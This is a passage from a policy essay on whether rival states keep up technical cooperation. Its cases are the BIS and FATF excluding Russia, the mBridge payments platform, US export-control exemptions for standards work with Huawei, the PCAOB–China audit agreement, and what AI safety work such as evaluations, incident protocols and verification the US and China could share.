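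By early 1948 the governments had set the resolution aside because the BIS was useful again, although no one had cleared it. Functionalists can fairly claim this as a success, since a shared practical need saved the institution even though the strongest state wanted to close it. Czechoslovakia did less well. It lost almost 45.5 tonnes of gold during the war, according to the Czech central bank (CNB), and recovered only some of it, most of that in 1982, after what Michálek describes as decades of American obstruction.

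### What Russia lost after 2022

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after the full invasion of Ukraine, the BIS said it had suspended the Russian central bank's access to all its services, meetings and other activities. A spokesperson told Reuters that the BIS was following the sanctions that applied to it and would not let anyone use it to get around them (*BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services*, 2022). The National Bank of Ukraine had asked for the suspension, according to its *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*. The British government said the Bank of England had also been in contact with the BIS.

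The BIS suspended Russia from its banking services and its meetings at the same time. The banking suspension had a clear purpose, because Western governments had just frozen much of Russia's reserves and a BIS account could have let Russia keep making payments. But attending meetings about how banks should measure risk would not have helped Russia pay for weapons.

Russia's position on the Basel Committee is less clear. The committee had 27 members after its 2009 enlargement and later added the European Union. It still lists 28 jurisdictions, which suggests that Russia formally remains a member. But the committee meets at the BIS, so the suspension probably prevents Russian supervisors from attending.

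The FSB's secretariat is also at the BIS, but the board answers to the G20, to which Russia still belongs. The FSB has 25 member jurisdictions in 2026, as it did before the invasion, so it too seems not to have expelled Russia. A seat is of little use to a country that cannot attend, but letting Russia keep it spares the other members a formal fight over expulsion in bodies that decide by consensus and include China and India.

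The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, acted more openly and in two steps. In June 2022 it barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles, from decisions on standards, membership and peer reviews, and from supplying assessors to review other countries. On 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion, it suspended Russia's membership. The FATF had never suspended a member before, according to Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia’s task force membership* (2023).

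Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia’s membership over Ukraine war* reports that Russia remains a member but cannot attend meetings or see documents. It must still apply the FATF's standards and pay its dues. Russia also stayed in a Eurasian regional body that works with the FATF, so some technical contact continued.

The FATF gave the war as its main reason for excluding Russia. It also cited reports of arms trading with countries under United Nations sanctions and cyberattacks from Russia. It did not argue that Russia's laws against money laundering had become weaker, so a body of specialists had excluded a country for its general conduct rather than for failings in the field they regulate.

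The FATF later repeated that Russia's suspension "continues to stand", as AML Intelligence's *FinCEN circulates jurisdictions coming on/off FATF watchlist* reported. Neither the FATF nor the BIS appears to have readmitted Russia by 2026.

### mBridge: settling payments without dollars

While the BIS was helping to enforce sanctions, it was also helping to build mBridge, a payments platform that does not need the dollar. It started the project in 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. *Project mBridge reaches minimum viable product stage and invites further international participation* (2024) reports that in June 2024 the platform reached a basic working version and Saudi Arabia's central bank became a full member.

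mBridge uses central bank digital currencies, which are electronic money that a central bank issues directly. Only banks use these currencies on mBridge, and the banks record every transfer on a ledger the members share. Suppose an importer in Dubai owes a supplier in Shenzhen 10 million yuan, worth about 5.5 million dirhams.

1. The importer's bank gives up 5.5 million dirhams from its account at the UAE's central bank, which issues it the same amount in digital dirhams.
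2. Another bank on the platform agrees to sell it 10 million digital yuan for those dirhams.
3. The platform makes both transfers together. If one fails, neither goes through.
4. The importer's bank sends the digital yuan to the supplier's bank, which credits the supplier. That bank can exchange the digital yuan for an ordinary balance at the People's Bank of China.

Bankers call step 3 "payment versus payment". It protects each bank from paying its side of a trade and then finding that the other bank has collapsed. This happened when the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974, one of the failures that led central bankers to create the Basel Committee. mBridge dealt with a problem that supervisors had worried about for fifty years, and it could also make cross-border payments faster and cheaper.

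But the payment uses neither dollar clearing nor SWIFT. The United States could still threaten the participating banks with secondary sanctions, though it would first have to learn what they had done.

Step 2 of the platform works only if some bank wants the dirhams. Banks often trade smaller currencies through the dollar because it is easier to find a buyer that way. A platform without dollars works best where trade is roughly balanced, or where one currency, such as the yuan, is useful to everyone.

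By October 2024, 39 commercial banks were taking part, according to a report on the website cryptonewz (2024). Between April and September that year, 35 of them made transactions in the digital currencies of the four founding members.

### Why the BIS left

Russia was not a member of mBridge. The concern was that Russia might join later or that its partners might copy the technology. Russia hosted a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in October 2024 and promoted ways to pay without the dollar. Kitco's *BIS withdraws from Project mBridge after BRICS lauded its potential* (2024) connects the group's interest in the platform to the later withdrawal of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

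At a banking conference in Madrid on 31 October, an interviewer asked Agustín Carstens, the head of the BIS, whether mBridge could help BRICS countries get around sanctions. Carstens rejected the idea and announced that the BIS was leaving the project. He called mBridge a success from which the BIS had "graduated" and denied that politics was the reason for leaving, according to Ledger Insights. He said the BIS had been involved for four years and its partners could now carry on by themselves.

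This explanation is partly believable, because the BIS runs such projects through its Innovation Hub, which develops ideas with central banks and does not aim to operate payment systems itself. But Carstens also said that mBridge was still years away from being mature enough to operate, and less than five months earlier the BIS had invited more central banks and companies to take part. This was an odd time to hand over the project. The sanctions question is a more likely explanation for the timing than for the decision to hand it over at some point, though no public document settles the matter.

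The BIS also had its own reason to leave. It had promised in 2022 that nobody would use it to get around sanctions, and it could not guarantee this on a platform where other central banks decided who could make payments.

### What happened to mBridge afterwards

The remaining members continued without the BIS. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (2026) reported that China was preparing to launch the platform commercially. The next month, the Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, used the platform for two transfers of more than $1.7 billion each, according to Wu's *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet* (2026).

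Those were the platform's largest transfers to date, but together they came to about 0.2 percent of what the dollar clearing house CHIPS handles in a day. mBridge will seriously compete with the dollar only if many more banks use it for ordinary trade.

It has also lost Saudi Arabia as a member. Leahy and Leng (2026), in *China competirá contra el dólar con pagos digitales*, listed the country among the launch's backers in June, but in September the Saudi central bank told the Financial Times that it had left on 13 May 2025, after completing a planned trial (statement quoted in kiffmeister, 2026, *Kiffmeister’s #Fintech Daily Digest (20260920)*). The Saudis, like the BIS, described their departure as the scheduled end of a successful project.

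The BIS's withdrawal protected its reputation but did not stop the work. The BIS was the only participant that answered to central banks in both the West and China, so its exit gave Western central banks less say over the rules on who may use the platform. Staying might have done more to prevent sanctions evasion, if that was the aim, but the BIS's name would have made a platform it did not control look safer to other central banks.

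### What continued and what stopped

The revised version of realism explains what happened to payments fairly well. The BIS closed its services to Russia and left mBridge. Both the services and mBridge could have given a sanctioned country a way to pay. In 1939, by contrast, the British government allowed a valuable transfer to a likely enemy and changed its policy only once the two countries were at war. A government can apparently fail for some time to act on the danger in a technical procedure, even when members of its own parliament point it out.

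Realism does not explain why Russian officials lost their place in meetings about standards. Those meetings gave Russia little it could use against anyone, so functionalism also predicts that Russian officials would have kept attending. The power explanation does better, because contact between experts ended soon after the strongest states made a political decision. The BIS acted within two weeks of the main Western financial sanctions.

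Cooperation through published standards was harder to cut off than cooperation through meetings. Russia can still read and apply the Basel rules, and the FATF still expects it to follow standards that it no longer helps to write. But Russia lost the chance to argue over the next version and to question other regulators about how their own rules worked.

China stayed in all these bodies after they excluded Russia, its closest major partner, so it evidently valued its own place more than solidarity. But it also learned how quickly a central bank under sanctions can lose access to the BIS.

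The Russian case is a poor guide to what would happen to China in a similar crisis. Russia's banks are small by international standards, so the Basel Committee could continue without their supervisors with little effect on its work. If the committee excluded China, it would be writing rules for international banking without the country that has the world's largest banks.

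## Two disputes in which security law blocked experts and a deal restored contact

Western governments excluded Russian officials from technical meetings deliberately, but in 2019 the United States disrupted its own engineers' work with a Chinese company largely by accident. Undoing the damage took five years and three sets of rules. In a longer dispute over audits, Chinese secrecy law kept American inspectors away from the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. That dispute lasted more than a decade, until Congress threatened to ban trading in the companies' shares.

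### How discussing a draft standard became a possible crime

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. After that, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Revises Export Controls on Huawei* (2020), nobody could supply Huawei with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence. "Technology" in these rules includes know-how, so sharing it in conversation can count as an export.

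That was a problem for the engineers from competing firms who draft technical standards together in committees. These shared specifications let one company's phone work on another company's network, and Huawei was one of the largest contributors to the 5G mobile network standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the Commerce Department's export-control office, noted that although it had listed Huawei and 114 foreign affiliates, they were still active in many standards bodies that mattered to American companies.

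Suppose an engineer from an American chip company sits on one of these committees. She thinks a proposed error-correction method will drain phone batteries, and she wants to prove it with measurements from a chip her company has not released.

1. Her measurements can count as technology, because a competitor could use them to design a product.
2. Showing them to Huawei's engineers counts as an export, even if the meeting is in California.
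3. Before the listing she probably needed no licence, because ordinary technical information could go to most Chinese companies freely. Now she needs one for anything the export rules cover.
4. The rules do not cover published information, but her measurements are unpublished, and so is the draft under discussion.

A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so company lawyers had good reason to tell her to keep quiet or stay at home.

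The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is an American professional society that publishes journals and writes standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi. Within two weeks, in late May, it barred Huawei's staff from reviewing and editing papers because it feared that sending them unpublished manuscripts might be an illegal export. Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended its work with one of the IEEE's societies. On 2 June the IEEE lifted the ban, saying that the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to its publications. The law had not changed, so uncertainty about how it applied had been enough to stop the work.

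Standards committees waited longer. Six days after the listing, the department issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working on 5G standards with Huawei, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official gazette. In August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security posted an opinion on how the exception for published information applied to standards work, and withdrew it ten months later when it wrote the first exemption.

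### How much American participation fell

The Bureau later wrote in the Federal Register that, as a result, American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and some of those bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), which represents American chip companies, told the department that the listing had "particularly affected" its members' standards work. Another commenter expected its lawyers to forbid attendance at any meeting where a company on the Entity List might be present.

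At least one organization moved its legal home out of the United States. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open standard for designing processors, announced in November 2019 that it would move to Switzerland because some members worried about American trade restrictions.

Nobody seems to have produced figures such as how many Americans attended each committee before and after May 2019, or how many proposals they submitted. The evidence consists mostly of statements by companies and standards bodies that wanted an exemption, and by an agency explaining why it was granting one. That is enough to show that lawyers kept some engineers out of some discussions, but not whether Huawei or anyone else got a worse standard adopted as a result.

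### Three attempts at an exemption

The first permanent exemption took effect on 18 June 2020. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Announces New Rule Targeting Huawei to Facilitate U.S. Technology Standards Development* (2020), a company could disclose technology to Huawei without a licence if that kind of technology had needed no licence before Huawei was listed, and if the disclosure was for developing a standard in a standards body, not for doing business.

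The exemption covered only dealings with Huawei and its affiliates. In October 2019 the department had also listed several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, over their alleged role in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, so an engineer could now discuss a draft with Huawei but not with SenseTime at the same meeting. Companies also found the definition of a standards organization hard to apply. HSToday reported that their comments led the Bureau to revise the rule in September 2022.

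| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could receive the information | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Organizations listed under the Entity List's main provision | Anyone, including military end users |
| What Americans could share | Low-level technology and software | The same, plus some encryption technology and software | No change |
| Which work qualified | Developing standards in a recognized body | Work on a standard that its developers meant to publish | Also work on standards already published |

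The 2022 version of the exemption did not cover every legal provision the department used to restrict companies, and this gap grew as the department used the others. By July 2024, it had added more than 400 organizations to the Entity List under provisions outside the exemption. Participants had to keep checking who was present and which provision applied to each of them.

The 2024 rule dropped this approach. The export rules no longer apply if the information is low-level enough and the work is for a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. American engineers therefore no longer have to screen the other participants for this purpose, even when some are Russian. One of the Bureau's examples was the UN's civil aviation organization, where American and Russian officials both work on safety standards. The rule made it easier for Americans to meet with Russian aviation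 experts two years after the Bank for International Settlements had shut Russia's central bankers out of its meetings.

The Bureau defended the exemptions on national security grounds, rather than by arguing that standards were too technical to involve national security. It said any obstacle to American participation was "a national security threat to the United States", because other countries would write the standards instead. In April 2020 several Republican senators known for their hard line on China, including Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, had asked for an exemption on similar grounds.

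This fits poorly with the framing explanation, which expects contact to shrink when leaders put the national claim first. Officials kept that claim and used it to justify more contact, because staying away hurt the United States more than sharing low-level information helped Huawei. Realists can explain the reversal more easily, since attending turned out to give the United States a relative gain.

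### Does the exemption cover AI standards?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI that includes both the American and Chinese national standards bodies. In 2023, ISO and IEC published the subcommittee's standard for how organizations should manage their AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001.

The 2024 rule doesn't mention AI or these two organizations, but its definition is broad enough to include them. It covers any document that sets out, for common and repeated use, rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or the processes used to make them. It also covers conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). ISO charges for most of its standards, but the Bureau confirmed that a standard can count as published even if readers have to pay for it or join an organization,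 as long as anyone may do so.

The exemption still limits what participants may share. Under it, an engineer can explain how to record the results of an AI test, but she can't pass on closely controlled technology, such as methods for making the most advanced chips. The work must also concern a standard that anyone will be able to read. Some commenters had asked for a broader exemption. One organization warned that its members were losing access to time-sensitive information about cyberattacks and software flaws because exchanging it did not count as standards work. The Bureau agreed that such limits did some harm to security, but the final definition still requires a link to a standard.

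So the exemption probably covers American and Chinese engineers drafting a public method for testing AI, but it might not cover them if they exchanged information about a dangerous flaw they had just found.

### Why American inspectors wanted Chinese audit papers

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are, and works in more than 50 jurisdictions.

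Inspectors need an auditor's working papers because the published accounts don't show how carefully the auditor checked them. Suppose a company reports $500 million in the bank. A careful auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance and keeps the reply, while a careless one accepts a statement the company supplied. Both sign the same sentence in the annual report, so an inspector can see the difference only in their working papers.

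The Basel Committee's reviewers never had to ask for such files, because they graded only the text of China's rules. The PCAOB did ask.

DLA Piper (2022) notes that Chinese authorities refused, citing laws on state secrets. A file on an oil company may contain unpublished data about its reserves, and a file on an internet company may identify its government customers. Sovereignty was also at issue. A 2009 Chinese rule required working papers to stay in China and Chinese regulators to lead any inspection there. A revised securities law, in force since March 2020, barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China on their own.

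Auditors faced conflicting laws in the two countries. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for withholding papers. The firms said Chinese law barred them from handing the papers over. In 2015 the four largest settled for $500,000 each, but the settlement did not give the PCAOB's inspectors access.

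Negotiation without a threat did not work either. In 2013 the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's Ministry of Finance on sharing documents for investigations. The PCAOB later complained that cooperation under it was inadequate. The same three bodies signed the successful agreement in 2022.

### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $310 million of sales. Luckin's auditor said it had discovered the fraud, so better inspection might not have changed much. The scandal still helped a bill on audit access, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, through Congress. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2020, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Signs Statement of Protocol* (2022).

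Under this law, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. After three such findings in a row, the SEC must ban trading in companies that used those auditors in all three years. The PCAOB made its first finding about mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021, and two more in a row would have led to a ban in early 2024. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk, including the online retailer Alibaba (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022, *US PCAOB says is able to inspect firms in China*).

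In March 2022 the SEC began naming companies under the law, and Chinese shares in New York fell sharply. The PCAOB opened three investigations of auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong that month, and in April the CSRC started helping it obtain documents. The CSRC also proposed dropping the requirement that Chinese officials lead inspections. These concessions came months before any agreement, which suggests the threat was already working.

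The PCAOB, the CSRC and the Ministry of Finance signed their agreement on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of that date lists three conditions for complete access:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
2. Its inspectors can see complete working papers and keep information they need.
3. They can interview, and take testimony from, anyone who worked on the audits.

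The CSRC described the same agreement differently, saying that the Americans would get documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a Chinese official can deliver a file and sit in on an interview without limiting what the file contains. The difference in emphasis let the PCAOB tell Congress that it had complete access, and let Chinese regulators tell their superiors that no foreign agency was operating in China unsupervised.

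The two sides also found ways to protect sensitive information. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, said inspectors would view some items, such as personal data, without keeping copies, as they already did in certain other countries. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and light trading, but leaving also meant American inspectors would eventually lose the right to see new audit papers on them.

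### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

Gensler cautioned that the agreement would matter only if inspectors got complete access (National Law Review, 2022). To test that access, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong.

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (15 December 2022) describes how its inspectors tested the agreement. They chose the kinds of audits that China had previously kept from them, including some in categories it treated as sensitive, such as large state-owned companies. They began with three audits at one firm and two at the other. They added one at each when the firms supplied more details, and an eighth after learning something new on the first day of fieldwork. They read thousands of pages and twice asked Chinese authorities to transfer documents by a deadline.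 The authorities met both deadlines, withheld and redacted nothing, and arranged every interview the inspectors requested.

On 15 December the board withdrew its 2021 finding, which restarted the countdown to delisting. Its chair, Erica Williams, said that only the leverage Congress had created made access possible (PCAOB, 2022).

The PCAOB was judging its own success, and eight audits are a small sample from about 200 companies. But the inspection reports it published in May 2023 suggest it had seen real audit files. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Williams said the two firms audited about 40 percent, by market value, of the American-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. She expected inspections to reach firms auditing 99 percent by the end of 2023.

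Access also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PricewaterhouseCoopers' mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because more than 1,000 of their staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

### The audit agreement in 2026

Congress got what it wanted with the December 2022 finding, but kept up the pressure two weeks later by cutting the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The agreement survived the tariff war of 2025, even though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused in April to rule out removing Chinese companies from American exchanges.

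That September, PCAOB board member George Botic said the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected there. In his speech, PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*, he also identified a problem that the agreement does not solve. About 70 companies from mainland China had joined American exchanges so far that year, and most used auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect those auditors under its ordinary powers, but it then has to judge whether a firm in another country properly checked a business in China.

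In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The article also reports that Washington was stepping up its scrutiny of the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB head since the agreement took effect, and that the American side said it would not lower its standards. Four years earlier, the inspectors had tested the agreement from Hong Kong.

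### An exemption and a bargain

The United States could fix the standards problem alone because its own rules had caused it. China's government wanted its companies in those committees and had not asked the Americans to leave, so the Commerce Department needed no concession from China. It could also change its rules without going back to Congress. The audit dispute was different because Chinese officials knew what they were blocking and had defended doing so for years. Resolving it required persuading them or making the consequences of refusal worse.

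Congress put pressure on China by threatening companies that needed American capital. Carrying out the threat would also have hurt American investors and stock exchanges, so Chinese officials might have doubted that a regulator would do it. The law largely removed that doubt by requiring the SEC to act once the PCAOB had made enough adverse findings. It also gave the PCAOB a clear way to end the dispute, by finding that it had complete access. China would have found it much harder to satisfy a vaguer demand, such as better cooperation on financial transparency.

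The work was harder to define for standards than for audit inspections. The PCAOB had been inspecting auditors elsewhere for years and could ask for the same access in China. Standards work runs from drafting to testing finished products. The Commerce Department wanted to exempt this work but needed three attempts to define it, because its definitions kept leaving out things that engineers did.

Mitrany would have expected the common task to bring the specialists back together. Audit regulators shared an interest in catching fraud with each other and with both governments for more than a decade, but that alone did not restore contact. The power explanation fits the audit case better, because access began soon after Congress acted. But China's officials also had to believe that the inspectors would use the papers to examine auditors rather than collect intelligence. Neither government has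 publicly accused the other of breaking the agreement in that way.

Both arrangements have lasted so far, but they have different weaknesses. The United States can withdraw its exemption at any time, although American companies would object. The audit agreement depends on a finding that the PCAOB can also reverse at any time, and on Chinese companies continuing to value a listing in New York. Wu (2026) reports in *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* that fewer Chinese companies joined American exchanges in the first half of 2026 than ever before, though many were still applying. If that decline continues, the threat of delisting, which opened the audit files to inspectors, will gradually weaken.

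## What AI safety work rivals could share

Some material that AI safety officials might share is as harmless as the text of a capital rule. Other material, such as a list of the dangerous questions a model answered correctly, is more sensitive, like an auditor's file on an oil company's reserves.

An AI counterpart to the capital ratio would therefore have to be separable, meaning that officials could explain and compare it without giving a rival useful capabilities or secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of AI safety meet that condition.

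### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues chose four areas where countries had begun to cooperate or where prominent experts wanted them to. For each area, they asked whether joint work would make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other secrets (such as how a power grid works), or let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

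| Area | Example | Main danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Better suited |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States steer the standard toward their own companies | Better suited |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses the machines to build harmful systems | Harder |
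| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Test methods and material help an attacker | Harder |

These verdicts are judgements based on published work, basic game theory and conversations with experts. The study included no experiments and did not weigh the benefits of cooperation against the risks. None of its 22 authors listed a Chinese affiliation, so the list of risks may miss some that worry the Chinese government.

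Protocols were good candidates for sharing because they mostly record common knowledge and don't require access to anyone else's models. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, which details to report and to whom, while keeping their own databases. American and Chinese officials were exploring an alert system for incidents in September 2026, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

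The case for verification rests on a distinction between checking a claim and looking for new facts. If an inspector asks what data a developer used to train a model, the answer may reveal a great deal. If the developer has already named the dataset, the inspector only has to confirm it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members flew unarmed planes over each other's territory with sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. (The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so limiting what inspectors could see was not enough to keep it together.)

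Rivals also have a reason to develop verification tools together, since neither would trust a device the other had built alone. The study suggests doing the work in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The argument is more convincing for protocols than for verification. Two universities could use ordinary chips and a small model to study how to verify a training run. But using the method on a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) would eventually mean putting equipment or inspectors in a rival's data centre. The verdict covers only the research, which is the easier part. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that methods for checking how computing hardware is used are at an early stage.

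The risk of exposing secrets also varies widely within each of the four areas. Among evaluations, testing whether a model gives biased answers reveals much less than testing whether it can attack a power grid. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are infrastructure, but they are general software tools for running tests and carry little risk.

### How much American and Chinese researchers already share

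American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than those from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and kept that position. Still, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

These figures give limited support to the functionalists' weaker claim, that contact between experts survives rivalry. The study left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the figures cover almost none of the period after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

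Companies have also cooperated. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper AI models. Supporters of open research can point to the benefit for everyone, including American companies, while sceptics can point out that the laboratory also helped build up China's AI industry.

### Exchanging a test for biological weapons

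Suppose both governments want to know whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They have reason to ask. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of this kind of misuse. They recommend "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it. A simple one might work like this:

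1. Testers recruit people with no specialist training and divide them at random into two groups.
2. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use the model.
3. Everyone attempts harmless tasks that need some of the same skills.
4. Graders who don't know which group a person was in mark the results.
5. The testers subtract one group's success rate from the other's.

If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 16 of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance could move that result, is

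√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.16 × 0.84/100) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about −3 to +15 points, and the testers can't tell whether the model helped. They would need about 490 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

An American official could explain all of this to a Chinese official without naming any pathogens. This part of the protocol is easier to share than the others and most resembles the formula for a capital ratio. Sharing it would be useful because a government that tests too few people may wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

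| Part of the protocol | What the other government learns | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Method: group sizes, time limits, grading rules | How to run a comparable study and how far to trust its results | Very little |
| Method: techniques for getting the model's best performance | How to get more out of its own models | The techniques, though not the hours spent on them |
| Questions and answers | Which steps experts consider hardest, and a target for training a more dangerous model | Everything except broad topics and a few harmless samples |
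| Scores | How capable the model is and where its safeguards fail | Exact scores, if the government reports only whether the model passed a threshold |

However, if both governments keep their questions secret, neither can tell whether the other's test was any good. A government that wanted to release a model could set tasks the model was bad at helping with, then truthfully report a low score. The Basel Committee's grades had a similar weakness, because reviewers who read only the rules could not see bad loans.

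The governments could avoid part of this problem by testing the same publicly downloadable model, each with its own secret tasks. If one found a large uplift and the other found none, they would know that their tests differed, and they could discuss why without revealing the questions. The scores would also reveal little about either country's secret models, because the tested model is public. The governments would still have to keep a high score secret, because would-be attackers could use it to choose a model.

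### The case against sharing

Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the safety methods are themselves valuable. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people have rated highly. This makes the model easier to control and also more useful. Testers' tricks can also make models more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some models' standing instructions now include the phrase.

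Casper and Mindermann argue that countries can share much safety research while giving up little or no competitive advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. But they also write that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. If so, a method that makes agents reliable is very useful to whoever has it. Passengers who trust Airbus planes trust flying in general, which helps Boeing. But the United States may not benefit when Chinese commanders come to trust an AI system they had thought too unpredictable to use.

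Safety work could increase the danger in a close race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety sometimes raises the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result is theoretical, and it applies as much to safety research in one country as to research shared between two.

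Sharing test results also gives a rival intelligence. Former American officials said in July 2026 that safety talks would show Washington China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials could expect to learn the same things about the United States, but they could also read the American argument that talks would expose China's weaknesses, which gives them a reason to say little.

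This problem is most acute in verification. An inspector who counts chips will also see which chips they are and how the owner guards the building. Casper and Mindermann want research on hardware that could prove a country was keeping its promises without exposing proprietary information. Such hardware would answer much of the objection, but it is still a research priority and isn't ready for inspectors to install.

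RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting. Bucknall and colleagues also favour protocols, but the RAND paper leaves out the other area they favour, verification. Its approach would better protect American methods but give each government less reason to believe what the other reported.

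The objections are much weaker for work that is already public. A Chinese laboratory can read an American paper on uplift studies whatever the two governments decide, so a meeting mainly adds the chance to ask questions and correct mistakes. Secrets also leak. Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, where Soviet spies got past some of the tightest security of the war. Ord concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind one another even with similar security.

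### What the United States told its nuclear rivals

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans had an interest in Soviet weapons having good locks, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a nuclear war. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the Americans could also explain the early locks without revealing how their own warheads worked.

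The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases in which the United States tried to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, the results depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Engineers can pass on a simple idea in a conversation, but complex technology requires them to work together for longer and in more detail, which puts more secrets at risk.

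Some AI safety ideas are simple enough for rivals to share, such as keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it. A method for finding deception in the internal workings of a particular frontier model would be harder to share, because an engineer would have trouble teaching it without discussing the model.

The Soviet Union and the United States later went much further. In 1988, each let the other's scientists measure an underground nuclear explosion at its own test site. The measurements helped both governments accept the verification rules for a 1974 treaty that limited such explosions to 150 kilotons, and both ratified the treaty in 1990. So rivals have let inspectors into very secret places to measure one agreed number. By then, however, relations were improving quickly and both governments wanted the treaty.

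The Chinese case is less encouraging. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces scientific contact between the two countries to the political opening of the early 1970s, when the United States was far ahead and China was eager to learn. Their weapons laboratories began working together directly in the 1990s, but the collaboration ended amid accusations in Washington that China had stolen American warhead designs.

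Later work focused on terrorism, a threat to both countries. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford researchers and Chinese nuclear experts studied how to keep nuclear and radioactive material from terrorists (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed the official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

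The two governments stopped working together to protect radioactive material from terrorists, even though this work required little discussion of either country's weapons and both countries would suffer if it failed. This suggests that separability alone is not enough to keep rivals cooperating.
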